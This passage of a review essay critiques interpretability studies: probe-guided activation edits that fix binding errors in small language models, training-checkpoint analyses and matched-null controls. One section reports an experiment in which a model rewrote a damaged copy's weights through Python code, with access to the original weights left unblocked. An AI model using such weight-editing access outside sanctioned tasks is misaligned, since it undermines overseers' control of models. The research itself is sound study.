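Ravulapalli and colleagues also repeated the experiment three times on four models, and accuracy rose in all 12 runs. The four included OLMo-2-7B but not DeepSeek-Coder or Qwen2.5-1.5B, which failed more often, so the paper is wrong to describe the four as the models with the highest failure rates. The two omitted models had each gained less than 10 points in the main experiment, so the repeats provide little evidence about the weaker results.

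A separate implementation with a fixed site corrected 24.5 to 59.3 per cent of errors in four Pythia models, but at most 18.9 per cent in four small models from other families. Even edits that used the correct word fixed no more than 37.8 per cent of errors in the non-Pythia models, so a better probe would not have helped much.

### Where labels still enter

The edit uses no label for the prompt it is correcting, but it depends on labels from other prompts. Ravulapalli and colleagues trained the probe on the correct action words, grouped the training states by word to compute the averages, and chose the layer where the probe did best on validation prompts that the model had got wrong. The edit's strength may also depend on labels, because they describe it in one place as tuned for each model, although their main table uses 0.5 throughout.

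These labels can't reveal the test answers, because every prompt has new pairs. The tool-choice router, by contrast, in effect named the right action. The probe can learn from training how a state that carries "fold" differs from one that carries "sort", but it can determine which word applies only from the current state. The experimenters limit the probe to the six words in the prompt, though, which narrows the choice without favouring any of them.

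The probe might still be picking up something simpler than the binding, such as the most recent action word. To test this, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept a list of eight pairs fixed and asked about each noun in turn. A probe whose output didn't depend on the question would be right one time in eight. The probe did better than that on 15 of 16 models, and its average margin over all 16 was 37 points. So the state at the end of the prompt contains information about the particular noun in the question.

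The probe was much less reliable on prompts that a model got wrong. It found the right word in 29 per cent of these errors for the median model and 65 per cent for the best, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. When a later instruction in the prompt replaced an earlier pairing, the probe did little better than guessing.

In another experiment, they put the decoded pair into the prompt just before the question. Accuracy rose by an average of 20.5 points across six models, while inserting a wrong word lowered it in all 18 runs. DeepSeek-Coder gained 40.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. On what they describe as the same task, the probe was right on only 13.8 per cent of that model's errors, and correcting all of those would add about 10 points. They didn't keep records of individual trials, so nobody can check where the difference comes from.

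### The same repair during training

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, applied the edit to checkpoints of the Pythia models saved during training. On Pythia-1.4B, the edit corrected 1.9 per cent of errors at an early checkpoint and 66.8 per cent at the last. Either the probe finds the right word more often as training goes on, or the edited layer gains more control over the output.

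The experiment compares two arms. The oracle arm pushes the model towards the correct word from the dataset, and the decoded arm pushes it towards the word decoded by the probe. The table gives the number of errors each arm corrected.

| Model | Training step | Errors | Oracle arm | Decoded arm | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
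| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 29 | 18 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 35 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

These arms use a direction made from the probe's weights instead of from the average states. This is probably why the final decoded arm corrected 64.2 per cent of errors in Pythia-1.4B rather than 66.8.

At step 8,000, the oracle arm corrected 239 of 298 errors, so a push at this layer could already change most of the wrong answers. This doesn't show that the model held the correct answers, because the oracle arm took them from the dataset. Only the decoded arm's success depends on what the probe can find in the model, and that arm corrected just 56 errors.

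When the probe is right, the two arms apply exactly the same push. Any difference between them must therefore come from errors where the probe was wrong:

P(oracle corrects) − P(decoded corrects) = P(probe wrong) × [P(oracle corrects | probe wrong) − P(decoded corrects | probe wrong)]

The term in square brackets can't exceed 1, so the share of errors on which the probe was wrong is at least the gap between the arms. That gap is (239 − 56)/298, or 61 per cent, at step 8,000 and 25 per cent at the last checkpoint.

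Ravulapalli and Chadha conclude that their totals can't distinguish the effect of a better target from that of a more responsive layer. For the smaller model, another of their datasets allows a rough estimate, because it records how often the probe was right on errors in a different set of trials at the same checkpoints. If the push works equally well on errors where the probe is right and where it is wrong, the decoded arm should correct a share of errors equal to the probe's accuracy times the oracle arm's success rate.

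| Training step | Probe right on errors | Oracle arm corrects | Product | Decoded arm corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23% | 3% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 8,000 | 23% | 80% | 18% | 19% |
| 143,000 | 83% | 89% | 74% | 64% |

The last product is too high, at least partly because the probe must have been wrong more often in the steering trials than the 17 per cent recorded here. The trials and layers also differ. Even so, it is fairly clear that the layer became responsive between steps 1,000 and 8,000, and that most of the later growth came from the probe finding the right word more often. In Pythia-6.9B, the oracle arm also improved a lot after step 8,000, so both changes probably contributed.

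This estimate also suggests that we can largely predict the decoded arm's success from how often the probe is right and how often the oracle push works. The evidence that the model held the answer therefore comes mostly from the probe, while the decoded arm shows that the probe's reading is accurate enough to guide a repair.

At step 8,000, the edit lowered Pythia-1.4B's accuracy from 25.5 to 23.8 per cent. If it corrected about 56 answers, as in the table, it must have made about 63 of the 102 originally correct answers wrong.

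Further training can also make a probe less accurate. When another model was trained with reinforcement learning on code, the accuracy of a probe trained at the start fell from 86.4 to 71.4 per cent. A probe retrained at each checkpoint ended at 79.2 per cent, but retraining requires new labels.

### Whether the edit mends the model's own route

The design suggests that even a successful decoded repair adds a new route instead of mending the one the model normally uses. A classifier outside the model (the probe) reads a word from the state, and the experimenters' code looks up a vector for that word and inserts it at the same layer. The original model has no such connection. If the probe misreads a right answer, the repair can also install a wrong word, which restoring the model's own lookup should not do.

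Ravulapalli and colleagues tested one possible explanation of the original fault, that the layers after the edited one become insensitive to the binding when the model fails. The output was no less sensitive to the binding direction on wrong answers than on correct ones, which rules out this explanation but does not identify the actual cause.

The model might also lose the answer at the final step, where it turns the state into logits. A probe that outperforms the model does not prove this, as a counterexample from Ravulapalli and Chadha shows. Suppose the correct answer Z is 0 or 1, the final state stores Z, and the model's logits for answers 0 and 1 are 0 and Z − 2. The second logit is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1, so the model always answers 0. A probe on the state is right on every error, but so is a decoder that reads only the second logit, because the logits still contain the answer.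 Adding 1.5 to the second logit would correct every error.

They looked for such a loss in Pythia-1.4B by training one decoder on the final state and another on the logits of the action words. On 193 errors at the last checkpoint, the two performed about equally well. The state decoder got 14.0 per cent right and the logit decoder 18.1 per cent. This result gives no evidence of a loss at the final step, but both decoders were so weak that the test could easily have missed one. The correct word was the model's second choice in 43 of these errors, so some may be near misses.

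When the prompt version of the repair was tried on values computed by real Python programs, even wrong values corrected some errors on every model. On one model, the decoded value scored 0.49 and a wrong value scored 0.33. Part of the repair's effect therefore did not depend on the content of the decoded value.

### A fault that the researchers planted

Nobody knows the true fault behind a binding error. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) created a known fault in Qwen3.5 27B, which has 64 layers. They replaced eight rows of the MLP output matrix in layer 30 with random noise that had 200 times the matrix's usual standard deviation.

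An undamaged copy of the same model then tried to repair the damaged one. It could read the damaged weights, change them with Python code, and run up to 20 tests on practice problems. Fan and colleagues told it only that some values were corrupted.

The damaged copy's internal states grew sharply with depth, so the model first treated the earliest layers as the likely source of the fault. Its edits there failed. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with that matrix's median. The ratio was 1,397 in layer 30 and no higher than 162.3 anywhere else. Its final repair capped all weights in the layer 30 matrix and in 19 matrices from layers 0 to 10 at 15 times the median.

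| Version of the model | Correct on 200 new maths problems |
|---|---|
| Original | 58.5% |
| Damaged | 0.0% |
| All 20 matrices capped | 33.0% |
| Only the layer 30 matrix capped | 55.0% |

Capping all 20 matrices raised accuracy from 0 to 33 per cent, but only one of the changes was useful. Capping only the other 19 left the model broken, and adding those changes to the useful one lowered accuracy by 22 points. Someone who saw only the overall improvement might have credited all 20 changes.

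Leaked answers probably don't explain this repair. The model used practice problems with known answers to decide which edits to keep, but a cap on large weights can't store the answers to new problems. The full repair also raised accuracy on six image benchmarks from 7.3 to 70.2 per cent, although the model had tested it only on text. Fan and colleagues didn't block access to the original weights, but they report that none of the model's code opened them.

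The repair greatly weakened the noise in the eight rows but did not restore their original contents. The cap in layer 30 was 0.108, about ten times the matrix's usual standard deviation, and nearly all the noisy weights exceeded it. In an earlier test, noise at 20 times the usual level had left accuracy about the same (70.8 per cent, compared with 69.8 for the original). So the model did not need the original rows, and the repair worked by reducing the interference.

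This fault was unusually easy to find because it left an enormous outlier that a simple scan of the weights would reveal. Even so, the 2-billion-parameter model in the same family made no edit to its own damaged copy, and the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models made edits that fixed nothing. A binding error in a normally trained model probably leaves no comparable outlier.

### Fixed sites and matched nulls

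Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a standard for deciding when an edit is evidence that a model uses some variable. Researchers should choose the site by how well they can read the variable there, and fix that choice before they see the effect of any edit. They should also build a matched null, meaning a matched control that lacks the variable's identity, and count only the excess over it:

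specificity = Δ(edit) − Δ(null)

where Δ is the change that each edit causes in the output.

Eftekharizadeh's experiment shows why the choice of null matters. Eftekharizadeh told language models that an expert had picked a particular wrong option, had them answer the question and then explain their answer, and tested whether the explanation drew on the expert's opinion. In Llama-3.2-3B, a fitted direction almost perfectly captured which option the expert had named (R² = 0.95). Removing that direction changed the explanation's next-word probabilities more than removing a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted with scrambled option labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. The result therefore failed Eftekharizadeh's test, which requires less than 50 per cent, but it would have looked like a success if the random direction had been the only comparison.

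The binding repair follows the rule for choosing sites. Ravulapalli and colleagues chose the layer by how well the probe performed there on validation errors, without looking at whether the edit worked there. In the follow-up, Ravulapalli and Chadha left out an older analysis because its best layer had been chosen on the test data.

Its null is less convincing because a random direction has the right length but doesn't point towards any word. It therefore doesn't measure how much of the repair would come from pushing towards just any word in the prompt. A closer control would use the same average states but choose the target at random from the five words that the model didn't give. This would pick the correct word for about one error in five, so it should correct about a fifth as many errors as always pushing towards the correct word.

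We can estimate that null from the results for the eight models. On Pythia-1.4B, a random target would correct about 19 per cent of errors, compared with 67 per cent for the probe's word. The figures are 19 and 31 per cent on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 20 and 38 per cent on OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, so in those two models a random target would correct more than half as many errors as the probe's word. In the other six, it would correct less than 40 per cent as many. The estimate ignores sampling error, and Ravulapalli and colleagues don't report running such a null.

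Eftekharizadeh also recommends measuring how much each edit changes the state. One smaller model met the standard on one type of edit, but the real edit was about three times as large as the scrambled-label one and 12 times as large as the random one. The binding experiment avoids this mismatch because all its pushes are half as long as the state. In the damaged model, the caps on the 19 other matrices match poorly in size because a healthy matrix has few weights large enough for the cap to change.

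### Sufficient or necessary

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often claim more than their experiments can support. An activation edit that changes the output shows that the edit is sufficient, on average, over the prompts tested. Necessity is a claim about a particular input x₀, that without component S the output would have been different:

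y(x₀, with S removed) ≠ y(x₀)

Calling S "the" mechanism adds a third claim, that no other route would produce the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues use the term "control handle" for a steering vector that reliably changes behaviour. Such a vector may not match any variable in the model's computation. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed.

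The binding repair shows that a push at one layer and one token is sufficient to correct up to two-thirds of a model's errors. To test whether the probe's direction is also necessary, researchers could remove it on prompts that the model gets right. If the model still answered correctly, it wouldn't need the direction. Neither binding paper reports this test.

Capping the layer 30 matrix was sufficient to restore most of the damaged model's lost accuracy. We know the noise was also necessary for the failure because Fan and colleagues added it themselves and kept the original model, which differs only in the eight rows they changed and solves many of the problems. A different repair might also restore the answers, such as an edit that makes later layers ignore the eight noisy coordinates without changing the damaged matrix.
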